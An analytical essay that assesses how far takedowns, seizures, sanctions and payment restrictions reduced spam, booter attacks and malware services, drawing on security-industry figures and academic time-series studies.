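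The calculation assumes that issuers would be willing to list any bank, which in one respect makes the defenders' task look easier than it would be. The table includes Wells Fargo, which handled Greenline's payments, as well as banks in Germany and Canada. Issuers could refuse payments to a small bank in Azerbaijan and inconvenience few American customers, but refusing whole categories of payment to a large American bank would disrupt many legitimate shops. A spammer with an account there would therefore be harder to dislodge this way, although Wells Fargo would presumably have been easier to persuade to close the account directly, since it operated under American law.

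The earlier restrictions on online gambling payments, which Levchenko and colleagues cited as a precedent, are good evidence that issuers can refuse payments by type. They are weaker evidence that refusing payments works, because the researchers didn't report whether Americans gambled less or gambling sites found another way to get paid. Spam payments were also harder to single out. An issuer can recognize gambling payments by the merchant's type of business, but many online pharmacies are legitimate, so the blacklist would have needed someone to keep buying from spam shops and identifying their banks.

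The researchers didn't examine the political obstacles in detail. They believed American law gave issuers grounds to refuse payments for regulated drugs, counterfeit brands and pirated software, but the grounds were less clear for herbal remedies, which were largely unregulated. They also noted a common view among spammers that the shops met a genuine need and that Western governments opposed them to protect Western companies. They thought this view had support in many of the countries where the banks were located. A blacklist run by American banks would have been easy to portray as protection for Western companies too. It would also have required competing issuers to act on a shared list and refuse payments their customers had chosen to make.

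## Spam volumes before and after the McColo and Rustock shutdowns

Spam fell sharply after two server shutdowns, although MaxiDed's records make hosting look like a poor target because its merchants had far more servers to offer than they could sell. In November 2008, worldwide spam fell by more than half within hours when two network companies cut off McColo, a single hosting firm in California. It fell sharply again in March 2011, when Microsoft seized the servers that controlled the Rustock botnet. The first drop lasted about four months. A year after the second, spam was still well below its earlier level, but other causes may explain much of that decline.

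### The disconnection of McColo

McColo rented out servers in San Jose, but the people behind it were in Moscow, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. Spamhaus, which publishes blacklists of spam sources, had been warning about the firm for several years. Clayton (2009) notes in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that McColo's customers included botnet operators, fake pharmacies and sites with images of child sexual abuse, and that complaints had no effect.

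Brian Krebs, then a security blogger for the Washington Post, investigated McColo for four months, according to eWeek's *Notorious Spam-Linked Web Hosting Service Goes Offline*. He took his evidence to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the rest of the internet. Both cut it off on 11 November 2008. In Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008), a manager at IronPort, an email security company, says McColo lost its connection at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time and spam dropped immediately.

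The computers that sent the spam were still infected, but they stopped sending it because six major botnets, including Srizbi and Rustock, had their control servers at McColo. A replacement server would have cost the operators very little, but they had to find a way to tell the infected computers where it was, and those computers took their orders from the servers that had just gone offline. This can make a control server much harder to replace than a web server, which a spammer can move by pointing a domain name at a new address.

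Rustock's operators got a chance to redirect their infected computers on Saturday, 15 November, when McColo came back online through a reseller's connection to the Swedish network Telia. Telia received complaints and cut McColo off again within about 12 hours, but by then McColo had sent large amounts of data to Russia. Researchers at the security company FireEye saw computers infected with Rustock receive instructions to report to a Russian server from then on, according to Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control*.

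Srizbi's operators relied on a fallback in their malware. Infected computers could generate new domain names and check them for instructions, so the operators only had to register one of those names (Krebs on Security, 2011). Security researchers had registered some of them first, but one researcher called this "just a way to buy us time" (*Massive botnet returns from the dead*). Srizbi reconnected through servers in Estonia later that month. Defenders quickly got those servers disconnected too, which left the botnet with a single control server in Frankfurt (The Register, 2008). A third botnet, Mega-D, was sending large volumes of spam again by 8 December (Dark Reading, *Mega-D Botnet Returns After McColo Shutdown*, 2008).

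### Estimates from 5% to 90%

Spamhaus saw spam fall by about 60%, but knew of reports ranging from 5% to 90%. IronPort measured a drop of more than 40%. IT Pro's *Spam volumes will be as big as ever, says Google* reports a 70% drop for Postini, a Google service that filtered email for businesses. Spamhaus thought the range was too wide to be explained only by differences in the kinds of spam that providers receive. It suspected that the lower figures came from companies that counted spam only after a blacklist had refused connections from known spam senders.

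For example, suppose a provider receives 100 spam messages a minute, 60 of them from botnets controlled through McColo. Botnet spam is relatively easy to blacklist, so the provider's blacklist stops 57 of those 60 but only 20 of the other 40.

| | Before the shutdown | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages that arrive | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| Spam messages that get past the blacklist | 23 | 20 | −13% |

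Both measurements are correct, but only the first shows how much less spam the botnets sent. Spamhaus advised anyone whose delivered spam had fallen by more than 30% to start filtering connections. The example supports this advice, although Spamhaus also supplies the blacklists used for this filtering.

Some of the highest figures came from single mail servers. In *McColo*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, mike (2008) reported a drop from about 400,000 attempts a day to under 40,000. But he dated the drop from 5 November, six days before McColo went offline, and he was writing only about six hours after the shutdown.

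Clayton examined seven weeks of incoming email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply after the shutdown, while legitimate email stayed within its usual range, so the drop wasn't due to the provider losing mail. The mix of spam changed too. For some customers, the provider rejected messages to addresses that didn't exist. This stopped 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown, but only about 50,000 a day afterwards. Blacklists also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam.

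Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) concluded that people who relied mainly on blacklists wouldn't have seen much less spam in their inboxes. Clayton's evidence is limited. The blacklist figures cover only a few customers and end within days of the disconnection. Before the shutdown, various early checks across the whole provider removed between 32% and 56% of spam, and a more resource-intensive content filter examined the rest. Afterwards, the early checks removed about 43%, near the middle of that range, and the content filter also had much less spam to examine.

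### Four months to recover

*Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam began to rise again after two weeks. By January, Postini's volume was 156% above its low point. The low point was 30% of the old level, so spam had recovered to about 77% of that level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dates the full recovery to the second half of March, while eWeek reports that MessageLabs, Symantec's filtering service, dated it to February.

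Both dates could be right. The two companies filtered email for different customers, and the date of recovery depends on what counts as the old level. Google compared seven-day averages. Spam at Clayton's provider had varied so much from day to day before the shutdown that choosing different days could easily have moved the date by weeks. Google (2009) recorded its highest volume of 2008 on 23 April, so spam could return to its November level and still be below that peak.

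Even a return to the old level doesn't prove the effect had worn off, because spam might have kept growing without the shutdown. Google measured average growth of 0.3% a day in the third quarter of 2008. At that rate, spam would have been roughly 50% higher in late March than in early November, so a return to the November level would mean the shutdown was still reducing spam. But growth had been slowing all year. If it would have stopped in November anyway, spammers had fully recovered by March.

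*Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) used a security vendor's ratings of email senders and found fewer spammers after the shutdown, with reductions in 87% of the regions that sent spam. Spam volume still recovered. If both findings apply to the same weeks, the remaining spammers must have been sending more on average. Google, by contrast, guessed that spammers had built sturdier botnets and were running them below capacity to avoid exposing another hosting firm.

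Later shutdowns of hosting firms had less effect. In 2009, spam recovered less than a month after 3FN went offline and two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Botnet operators had learned the risk of keeping their control servers in one place. Defenders began targeting the botnets themselves instead of the hosting firms.

### Seizing Rustock's servers

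By 2011, Rustock's operators had spread their control servers over many hosting firms, nearly all in the United States. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that Rustock had more than 100 control servers, only two of them abroad, and that the average server had lasted 251 days. FireEye thought connections to American addresses attracted less suspicion than connections to Russia or China. American courts also had jurisdiction over the servers in the United States.

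In February 2010, Microsoft had already gone to court and won control of 276 domain names used to run the Waledac botnet, but that legal approach didn't allow it to seize hardware. For Rustock, it used the Lanham Act, a trademark law that lets a court order the seizure of counterfeit goods without notice and hold a hearing several days later. Rustock's emails advertised fake Viagra and promoted lottery scams that misused Microsoft's trademarks, and Microsoft argued that the control servers would contain templates for these emails. Pfizer, which makes Viagra, supported the case with test purchases from the pharmacies.

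On 16 March 2011, US marshals and Microsoft staff went to hosting firms in several cities and took the hard drives from Rustock's servers. Surprise mattered because in 2008 Rustock's operators had saved part of their botnet after only a few hours online. One of the firms, Wholesale Internet in Kansas City, had 16 of the servers and told Krebs it had never heard of Rustock. Spamhaus and Shadowserver, another group that reports abuse to hosting firms, said they had sent Wholesale Internet several reports in the previous six months.

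The court also gave Microsoft more than 1,500 domain names that infected computers could use to find new control servers. Microsoft registered others that the malware might look for later and asked domain registries to help block more. A researcher who had studied Rustock thought it might generate names from the headlines on popular websites, in which case defenders couldn't have listed them all in advance.

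Microsoft then worked with internet providers to clean the infected computers. It counted 1,601,619 infected internet addresses in late March and 421,827 in mid-September, a drop of 74%. The drop was 85% in India, which had the most infections, and 58% in the United States. These aren't counts of machines, because a computer can appear under more than one address. Some of the decline would also have happened anyway as people replaced their computers. Still, anyone who regained control of Rustock in September would have had a much smaller botnet.

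### Spam after Rustock

Symantec estimated that worldwide spam fell from about 52 billion messages a day to 33 billion a day one week after the Rustock seizure, according to eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011). For March as a whole, the drop was only about 2%, partly because half the month came before the seizure. Symantec also reported that other botnets were sending more spam. Bagle, which hadn't been among its top ten botnets of 2010, was now the largest, sending 8.31 billion messages a day and taking over the pharmacy advertising. It looks as if spam moved from Rustock to other botnets, but Bagle's total doesn't show how much of its spam was new.

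The drop of 19 billion was larger than Rustock's entire output, which Symantec put at 13.82 billion a day, or 28.5% of all spam. Rustock sent spam in bursts, nearly every other day, so the 52 billion may reflect an unusually busy period. Security companies also disagreed about how important Rustock still was. A reader of Krebs on Security cited figures from M86 showing Rustock at only 5% of spam the week before, and a Commtouch employee commented that her company saw no significant reduction.

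Spam stayed at the lower level, however. IT Business Edge's *June 2011 Spam and Phishing Report* (2011) gives Symantec's estimates of 36.9 billion spam messages a day in April, 41.7 billion in May and 39.2 billion in June. The German email security company eleven saw spam fall by more than 60% within 24 hours of the seizure. According to Dark Reading's *Rustock Botnet* (2012), the company reported that spam in February 2012 was 61.2% lower than a year earlier, despite a temporary rise in late 2011. But two more harmful kinds of email increased over the same year. Emails carrying malware rose by 50.5%, and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or bank details, rose by 145%.

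Some companies reported spam as a share of all email, which can hide large changes. If *V* is the volume of spam and *L* the volume of legitimate email, then:

spam share = *V* / (*V* + *L*)

Symantec estimated that 121.5 billion spam messages were sent each day in June 2010, making up 89.3% of email. A year later, the volume had fallen by about two-thirds, but the share had fallen only to 72.9%. Kaspersky, another security company, put the share for June 2011 at 83.3% in Securelist's *Spam report* (2011). If there was as much legitimate email as Symantec's figures imply, Kaspersky's share would mean about 73 billion spam messages a day, nearly twice Symantec's estimate for that month.

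Symantec's figures for the two years imply almost exactly the same amount of legitimate email, about 14.6 billion messages a day. The company may therefore have measured spam's share of email and calculated the volume by assuming that legitimate email hadn't changed. If so, the spam volumes are less certain than they look.

### Other reasons for the decline

After the 2011 shutdown, Rustock's operators had much less to rebuild with than the botnet operators hosted at McColo had in 2008. The McColo operators lost their servers but could still reach their infected computers through a brief reconnection or a new domain name. Microsoft took Rustock's servers and blocked the known fallbacks at the same time, and cleanup then removed most of the infected addresses within six months.

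This explains why Rustock stayed offline, but not why total spam stayed low. The people who advertised through Rustock could have hired another botnet. Symantec's estimates also show that most of the decline came before the seizure:

| Date | Spam messages a day |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | 121.5 billion |
| Just before the seizure, March 2011 | About 52 billion |
| One week after the seizure | About 33 billion |
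| June 2011 | 39.2 billion |

Daily spam fell by about 82 billion messages between June 2010 and June 2011, and about 70 billion of that drop came before Microsoft seized any servers.

Microsoft's email filters blocked 89.2 billion spam messages in July 2010 and 21.9 billion in May 2011. PCR's *Microsoft reveals massive decrease following botnet take-down* (2011) quotes Microsoft's view that the size of the drop showed the benefit of operations against the Rustock and Cutwail botnets. But CircleID's *Spam continues to drop* (2011), which used data that also went into Microsoft's reports, dates the start of the decline to about April 2010 and says that takedowns usually reduce spam only temporarily.

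One rival explanation is the closure of SpamIt, the pharmacy program whose leaked ledgers showed large payments to Rustock's operators. SpamIt shut itself down around 1 October 2010, and its affiliates had to find other programs to advertise for. According to Symantec, Rustock was sending about 44 billion messages a day by the end of 2010, so its output had already fallen by more than two-thirds when Microsoft acted. In the M86 figures, Rustock almost disappeared in September, close to the time SpamIt closed.

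Those two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If Symantec was right, Rustock was still sending almost half of the world's spam well after SpamIt closed, which suggests its operators had found other customers. Total spam had also begun to fall months before the closure, so the closure can't have started the decline, though it probably contributed to it. The pharmacies' share of spam fell from 64.2% to 40% by June 2011, but this doesn't help separate the causes, because Rustock mostly advertised pharmacies too.

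Arrests may also have contributed to the decline. TheBlaze's *Email spam down 82 percent since July 2010* (2011) reports that Krebs credited both arrests and takedowns. But some cases came too late to have caused the early decline. A Moscow court approved the arrest of Pavel Vrublevsky, reportedly the owner of RX-Promotion, in late June 2011, after most of the drop had happened. Securelist notes that the charge concerned an attack on a payment company. His arrest might still have helped keep spam from recovering.

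Spammers were also finding email less worthwhile. A commenter on CircleID's article estimated that internet providers were blocking more than 98% of botnet spam, and that botnets' share of all spam had fallen from about 95% to 80%. If the amount of other spam had stayed the same while its share rose from 5% to 20%, total spam would have fallen to a quarter of its old level. Other commenters pointed to spam on Facebook and Twitter. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of a Dutch program against botnets, describes spam as having become a less important part of the botnet business. It cites industry reports in which spam fluctuated around roughly the same low level after 2012.

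### Comparisons without a control group

A comparison of spam before and after a shutdown combines two things:

observed change = effect of the shutdown + effect of everything else that changed

Over a few hours, factors other than a shutdown usually change spam volume little. On the morning of the Rustock seizure, one observer saw the botnet's output fall from between 1,000 and 2,000 messages a second to one or two, and no gradual change in filtering or in the pharmacy business could have caused that drop. The immediate effects of both shutdowns are therefore well established. Over a year, the other factors could easily matter more than the shutdown.

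In 2015, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, tried to separate the effects of 12 takedowns from the ordinary ups and downs of spam. They used a decade of messages to a spam trap, a domain with email addresses that no real person uses. For each of 260 internet providers, they calculated *W*, the number of spam-sending addresses per customer each week. Their model predicts *W* from its value the week before and from other factors, such as national income. It also includes a term *bⱼ* for each week *j* after a takedown, from week 0 to week 6:

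ln *W*(*t*) = *β* ln *W*(*t* − 1) + other factors + *bⱼ*

cumulative effect = e^(*b*₀ + *b*₁ + … + *b*₆) − 1

The results for the events around McColo, SpamIt and Rustock were mixed:

| Event | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| SpamIt closes, October 2010 | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Rustock, March 2011 | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood, April 2011, combined with Rustock | −7.3% | +13.8% |

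The increase after McColo is surprising because eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* reports that one security company still put spam volume in December 2008 at about 40% of its September level. Spamhaus had predicted that botnet operators would infect many new computers to replace those they had lost, which could raise the number of senders while volume stayed low. But Edwards and colleagues report essentially the same results when they counted messages instead. They acknowledge that their single trap may have received an unusual mix of spam.

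The Rustock takedown was one of only three that showed a significant reduction in spam after six weeks. But Coreflood, another botnet, went offline four weeks after Rustock, and the model couldn't separate their effects once the two periods overlapped. Its estimate for the two combined is an increase in spam, so the model is weak evidence that the Rustock seizure kept spam down for longer than a month.

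The model also lacks a control group, because each takedown happened in the same week for every provider. The *b* terms therefore include the effects of anything else that changed worldwide in those weeks. Edwards and colleagues say their model can't establish causes, but they thought other measures, such as better filtering, were probably more important than takedowns in the overall decline of spam.

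A good control group would be hard to find, because a shutdown can also affect the botnets that defenders left alone. If Rustock's customers moved to Bagle, for example, then the seizure increased Bagle's output. Comparing the two botnets would count that increase as part of the benefit and exaggerate how much the seizure reduced total spam. Comparing countries has a similar problem, since operators who lose infected computers in one country can look for new ones in another.

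## Later takedowns measured against trends: booters, malware services and hosting firms

When researchers have no control group, they can use a longer record from before a takedown to predict what would have happened without it. They have done this most carefully for booters, websites that sell attacks that knock their targets offline. A customer pays about $10 to $20 a month and enters an internet address, which the booter floods with traffic. Most victims seem to be home users, often people playing online games.

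### Comparing attacks with a forecast

This method, interrupted time-series analysis, starts with weekly counts over several years. Researchers fit a model to the long-term trend and to the rises and falls that recur in the same months each year. They then measure how far the counts after an intervention fell below the model's forecast. In simplified form, the booter models look like this:

ln(expected attacks) = starting level + growth × weeks elapsed + month effect + *b* × *D*

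*D* is 1 in the weeks when the intervention may have had an effect and 0 in other weeks. As in the spam model of Edwards and colleagues, the exponential converts *b* into a percentage, so a *b* of −0.393 means that attacks were about 32% below the forecast.

As with spam in 2008, an upward trend can hide the effect of a takedown. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) estimated that attacks grew by about 1% a week between June 2016 and April 2019. If attacks had stayed level for ten weeks, they would have been nearly 10% below the level predicted by that trend.

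Their counts came from honeypots, decoys that imitate the badly configured servers booters misuse. A booter sends such a server a small request with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. The honeypots recorded the victim's address without sending the flood. The researchers also checked these counts against the running totals of attacks that about 150 booters published on their websites.

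They found five periods when attacks were significantly below the forecast:

| Event | Attacks compared with forecast | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
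| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The longest effect, which lasted 13 weeks, came after booters lost a place to advertise. HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. The booters kept their servers, but customers had more trouble finding them. A replacement forum gained almost 800 members before it closed too. The HackForums closure may not explain the whole effect, because police in several countries arrested 34 people in a joint action against booter users during the same period.

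Webstresser was the largest booter when police seized it, but attacks fell for only three weeks. A broader operation in December 2018 took seven working booters offline at once, and the FBI announced three arrests. Collier and colleagues considered this operation the most effective intervention, although their model shows a larger drop after the Mirai sentencing. They gave the court cases less credit because their effects varied a lot between countries, and other events may have disrupted the market that autumn.

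The researchers looked for dips in the data first and then searched for events that could explain them, which weakens the evidence. A period picked because it is unusually low will tend to look significant, and with more than a dozen arrests, sentencings and seizures to choose from, some would fall near a dip by chance. But the booters' own totals dropped at the same times as the honeypot counts, so measurement error is an unlikely explanation. The differences between countries after the Webstresser seizure are also consistent with the seizure having an effect. Attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe, while the drop in Russia wasn't significant. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

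For one intervention, the United States served as a rough control group. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on the UK, which had been rising, levelled off almost entirely, while attacks on the United States rose faster than before. UK attacks began to grow again after the campaign ended. The adverts did not disrupt the booters' operations, so the most likely explanation is that they discouraged new customers.

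### Two waves of booter seizures

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger campaign. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of the booters then operating. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in the UK. On 5 May 2023, American authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in the first wave.

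Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours. After registering a new domain, operators typically needed eight hours to get the site working in the first wave and two hours in the second. They also relied less on American companies. The share of seized domains with an American registration fell from 88% to 69%.

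These figures suggest that operators learned from the first wave, but a higher return rate was likely in the second wave even if nobody had learned anything. The operators most willing to quit had already done so, and nearly all the remaining targets had shown that they would rebuild.

Vu and colleagues measured attacks with four datasets. Two came from separate honeypot networks, Hopscotch and AmpPot, and a third from Netscout, a company that helps networks defend against such attacks. The fourth was the booters' own totals. The table gives the approximate fall in weekly attacks after the first wave, followed by the models' estimates. The Christmas 2021 column shows what happened a year earlier, when there was no takedown. The Netscout figure in that column includes only attacks that use UDP, the kind of traffic most associated with booters.

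| Dataset | Observed fall, first wave | Model, first wave | Model, Christmas 2021 | Model, second wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | −44% | −39% | −37% | +27%* |
| AmpPot | −50% | −43% | +24%* | −33%* |
| Netscout (UDP) | −30% | −16% | −18% | +3%* |
| Booters' own totals | −18% | −13% | −9%* | 0%* |

\* Not statistically significant.

All four models show a significant drop in attacks after the first wave, but in every dataset the modelled drop is smaller than the observed fall. Attacks recovered within about six weeks, and in the Hopscotch data they then rose above their previous level.

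But the Christmas column makes it hard to say how much of the drop the seizures caused. In two of the datasets, attacks fell by about as much the year before. The data cover only two Christmases, so the models have little basis for estimating a normal one. Vu and colleagues thought the seizures probably contributed, because all four datasets showed a significant drop only in December 2022. They described the result as an upper bound on the combined effect of everything that happened then.

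The evidence that the second wave did little is stronger in some datasets than in others. The honeypot counts are too noisy to rule out a substantial fall. The Netscout and self-reported estimates are more precise, and their 95% confidence intervals exclude a drop of much more than 10%.

The earlier *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction. One booter quickly resumed business at a new domain. This suggests that the December 2018 result isn't peculiar to one set of honeypots.

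### Malware and ransomware services

The evidence on takedowns of malware services is thinner. Police usually report how many servers they seized, and security companies report when they first see the malware again. Neither measures how much crime the operation prevented.

Emotet was a botnet that installed other criminals' malware for a fee. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries took over its servers, and in April German police made infected computers remove the malware. Security researchers saw Emotet return in November, about ten months after the takedown, through computers that the TrickBot botnet controlled. Qakbot provided a similar service. The FBI had found more than 700,000 computers infected with it. In August 2023, the FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic to its own servers and sent infected computers a program that uninstalled the malware. Microsoft saw a new Qakbot email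 campaign in December, less than four months later.

LockBit, a service that rented ransomware to affiliates, lost its website and servers to an international police operation in February 2024. Vu and colleagues note that it resurfaced a week later, but in May the UK's National Crime Agency reported that monthly LockBit attacks in the country had fallen by 73%. The agency was assessing an operation it had led, and affiliates could have attacked the same victims with other ransomware, but the figure suggests that a service can reopen within days and remain much smaller for months.

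Lumma, a program that steals passwords, recovered more fully. Microsoft and law enforcement seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains in May 2025. The security company Trend Micro reported that the number of accounts Lumma targeted had returned to its usual level by July. A year later, Britain and the EU sanctioned people behind Lumma, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026).

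Since 2024, police have also attacked many of these services in rounds under the name Operation Endgame, which targets the malware that gives ransomware groups their first access to a victim's network. Volny.centrum.cz's *Operace Endgame rozbila zázemí tří malwarů, které kradly hesla nepozorovaně* puts the May 2024 round at more than 100 servers, and the May 2025 round at about 300 servers, 650 domains and 20 international arrest warrants. Another round followed in November 2025.

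In June 2026, police and companies acted against three services that criminals used in sequence. SocGholish put fake browser updates on hacked websites, Amadey installed more malware on the computers of people who fell for such tricks, and StealC stole their passwords. Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026) reports that the operation targeted 326 servers and 142 domains and froze more than €41 million in cryptocurrency. Amadey and StealC had different developers but relied on the same infrastructure, which let Microsoft take legal action against both together. Volny.centrum.cz notes that police announced no arrests.

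Europol argued that hitting the three services at once made it harder for attacks to succeed, spread or recover, according to ITPro's *‘This operation marked a shift in strategy’*. This is plausible, since a criminal who loses one service can't rely on the other two instead. However, StealC was a target again less than five months later. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that the November 2026 round took 102 StealC servers, along with servers used by two other malware operations, Gootloader and CastleRAT. StealC had either kept a sizable network through the first action or built a new one. The June total combines several services, so we can't tell from it whether StealC shrank in between.

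### Sanctions on hosting firms

In 2025 Western governments began to sanction more of the bulletproof hosts that supplied servers to malware services. Sanctions freeze a firm's assets in the country that imposes them and forbid people there from doing business with it. They don't disconnect servers, so their effect depends on how much the host needs suppliers, banks or customers in the sanctioning countries.

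In early 2025, the United States sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had supported LockBit attacks. The sanctions on Aeza, a larger Russian host, followed nearly five months later, according to RedGem's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Bulletproof Hosting Provider for Supporting Cybercriminals Behind Ransomware*. The EU sanctioned Stark Industries Solutions in May 2025, but Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* concluded that Stark had pre-empted the sanctions.

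The timing is clearest for Aeza, which the United States sanctioned on 1 July 2025 (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, 2025). On 20 July, blocks of Aeza's internet addresses began to move to a new network run by Hypercore, according to Silent Push, which sells data on malicious servers. Such a move changes which network other companies see as responsible for an address, but the customer's server can keep running. Silent Push's excerpted example is a single address, and the measurement is the company's own, but governments later reached the same conclusion about Hypercore.

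The Record reports that the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November as a front for Aeza. The same announcement, which Australia joined, covered another Russian host, Media Land. Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) lists three of Media Land's leaders and three affiliated businesses among the targets. In National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), an official predicted that the sanctions would make it harder for criminals to plan, launch and profit from their schemes. The official was describing the sanctions' purpose on the day they began.

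Aeza started moving its addresses 19 days after the first sanctions, and governments took another four months to sanction the company that received the addresses. The sanctions therefore failed the speed test for a chokepoint by a wide margin. Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* describes how Russian authorities had already detained two of Aeza's leaders over services to a drug market called BlackSprut, but those arrests hadn't closed the company either.

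Aeza also stayed connected to the internet. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* found that more than a dozen suspect hosts, including Aeza and other sanctioned firms, connected through the German company aurologic. A carrier like aurologic might be a better target than the hosts, as was the case with McColo, but only if the hosts can't quickly buy a connection elsewhere.

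Criminal groups can also rent cheap servers from small Russian firms, often with cryptocurrency, and abandon them after one or two operations, according to a journalist whom VSquare interviewed. Silent Push argues in a white paper that bulletproof hosting has expanded despite the sanctions. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the claim is consistent with the surplus of servers in MaxiDed's records.

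Sanctions can still make a host's purchases more awkward. In May 2026, police dismantled First VPN, a service that hid the origin of its customers' traffic and was used by many ransomware groups. The United States sanctioned it on 13 July (Mondaq, *OFAC Targets Cybercrime Enablers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*). According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* (2026), its administrator had used false names to buy servers from companies that might otherwise have turned him away because of complaints. His reputation was evidently a problem even before the sanctions, but First VPN had advertised since 2014, so the false names had worked well enough to keep it supplied.

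### Why some effects lasted longer

Interruptions were shortest where operators had another way to reach their customers. Booters announced new domains on the messaging service Telegram, so losing a website didn't cut them off from subscribers. Botnet operators have a harder time if defenders also block their backup channels and clean the infected computers, as Microsoft did with Rustock. Police also removed Emotet from infected computers, and it didn't return for ten months. Qakbot was removed from its victims' computers too, but its operators were still free to infect others, and new Qakbot emails appeared within four months.

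Services that reopen after a takedown may not get their customers back. Booters that reopened after December 2022 drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than before, even though most of their new domain names closely resembled the old ones. Messages in their Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300. Users had reason to be nervous, because the NCA had set up fake booters that collected registrations and then displayed a warning. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that these sites served to make people suspicious of every new booter. The fake sites got only about 7,000 visits in two months, so not many people can have seen them, but warnings about them spread on HackForums.

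This loss of trust hurt particular booters more than the trade as a whole. Attacks recovered in six weeks while visits to the reopened sites stayed low, so the attacks must have come from elsewhere, and Vu and colleagues suggest new booters or other methods. About a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one of them, so many customers already knew where else to look.

The effect of arrests is hard to isolate because police often make them on the same day as seizures. An arrest should stop that operator from reopening right away, but it can also send customers to a competitor. Collier and colleagues left open whether a takedown needs arrests to have a lasting effect. News of prison sentences had no consistent effect on attacks.

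### Displacement and the cost of starting again

The booter studies give good reason to think that takedowns mainly move crime around. The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters, and as the market recovered, the third came to hold about 60% of it. After December 2022, many small booters filled the gap. Customers can also change methods. Collier and colleagues believed that in 2019 some booters were switching from reflected attacks to botnets, which the honeypots can't detect, so some of the apparent reduction may have been a change of technique. But in December 2022, Netscout saw no rise in the other main type of attack, so an immediate switch is unlikely to explain that drop.

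Displacement also takes time, and victims benefit while it is happening. Smaller booters sometimes stopped working properly when a sudden influx of customers overwhelmed them. A rough measure of the benefit is the size of the reduction multiplied by its duration:

attacks prevented = reduction × weeks it lasted

The December 2018 seizures cut attacks by 32% for ten weeks, equivalent to stopping all attacks for about three weeks. Even if the first wave of seizures in 2022 caused the whole 13% to 43% drop over six weeks, that is equivalent to stopping all attacks for between one and two and a half weeks. Police time these operations for Christmas because attacks usually increase during the school holidays, so a short interruption then may prevent more attacks than one in spring.

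Police could in principle extend the benefit by repeating the operation. If each one worked for six weeks, they would need about nine a year to keep attacks down continuously. Vu and colleagues accept that seizures won't stop committed operators, but argue that regular disruption makes booters less reliable, harder to advertise and more tiresome to run. Their best evidence is that 23 of the 48 booters in the first wave never came back. Some operators offered their source code for sale or looked for other programming work.

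The second wave is a problem for this argument because starting again seems to have become cheaper. An operator who expects another seizure can buy spare domains in advance. Repeated takedowns should work better when each one takes something the operator can't stockpile as cheaply, such as a large network of infected computers or the €41 million frozen in June 2026.

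## What happened when card networks closed merchant accounts

Merchant accounts are much harder to stockpile than domain names. In 2011, brand owners and card networks began working together to close the accounts that took payments for illegally sold drugs and pirated software. McCoy and colleagues were already making regular purchases from the shops that used these accounts, and *Priceless* reports how the shops responded.

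### Visa's 2011 rules

Azerigazbank had said it would stop taking payments for spam shops if Visa prohibited them. Visa came close to doing that in June 2011, when it listed the unlawful sale of prescription drugs and the sale of counterfeit goods as examples of illegal transactions. It put online pharmacies in the same high-risk class as gambling and required banks to have $100 million in equity capital before they signed up new online merchants in that class. Visa also raised its fines and, from December, required intermediaries that served high-risk merchants to register.

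Brand owners gained a quicker way to complain, which they had negotiated in 2010 with payment companies and the White House official responsible for intellectual property. A complaint had four steps:

1. The brand owner made a test purchase from the shop.
2. It sent the evidence to the card network.
3. The network traced the payment to an acquiring bank and told the bank to deal with the merchant.
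4. If the bank did nothing, it faced fines that grew with each violation, and it could eventually lose the right to open merchant accounts.

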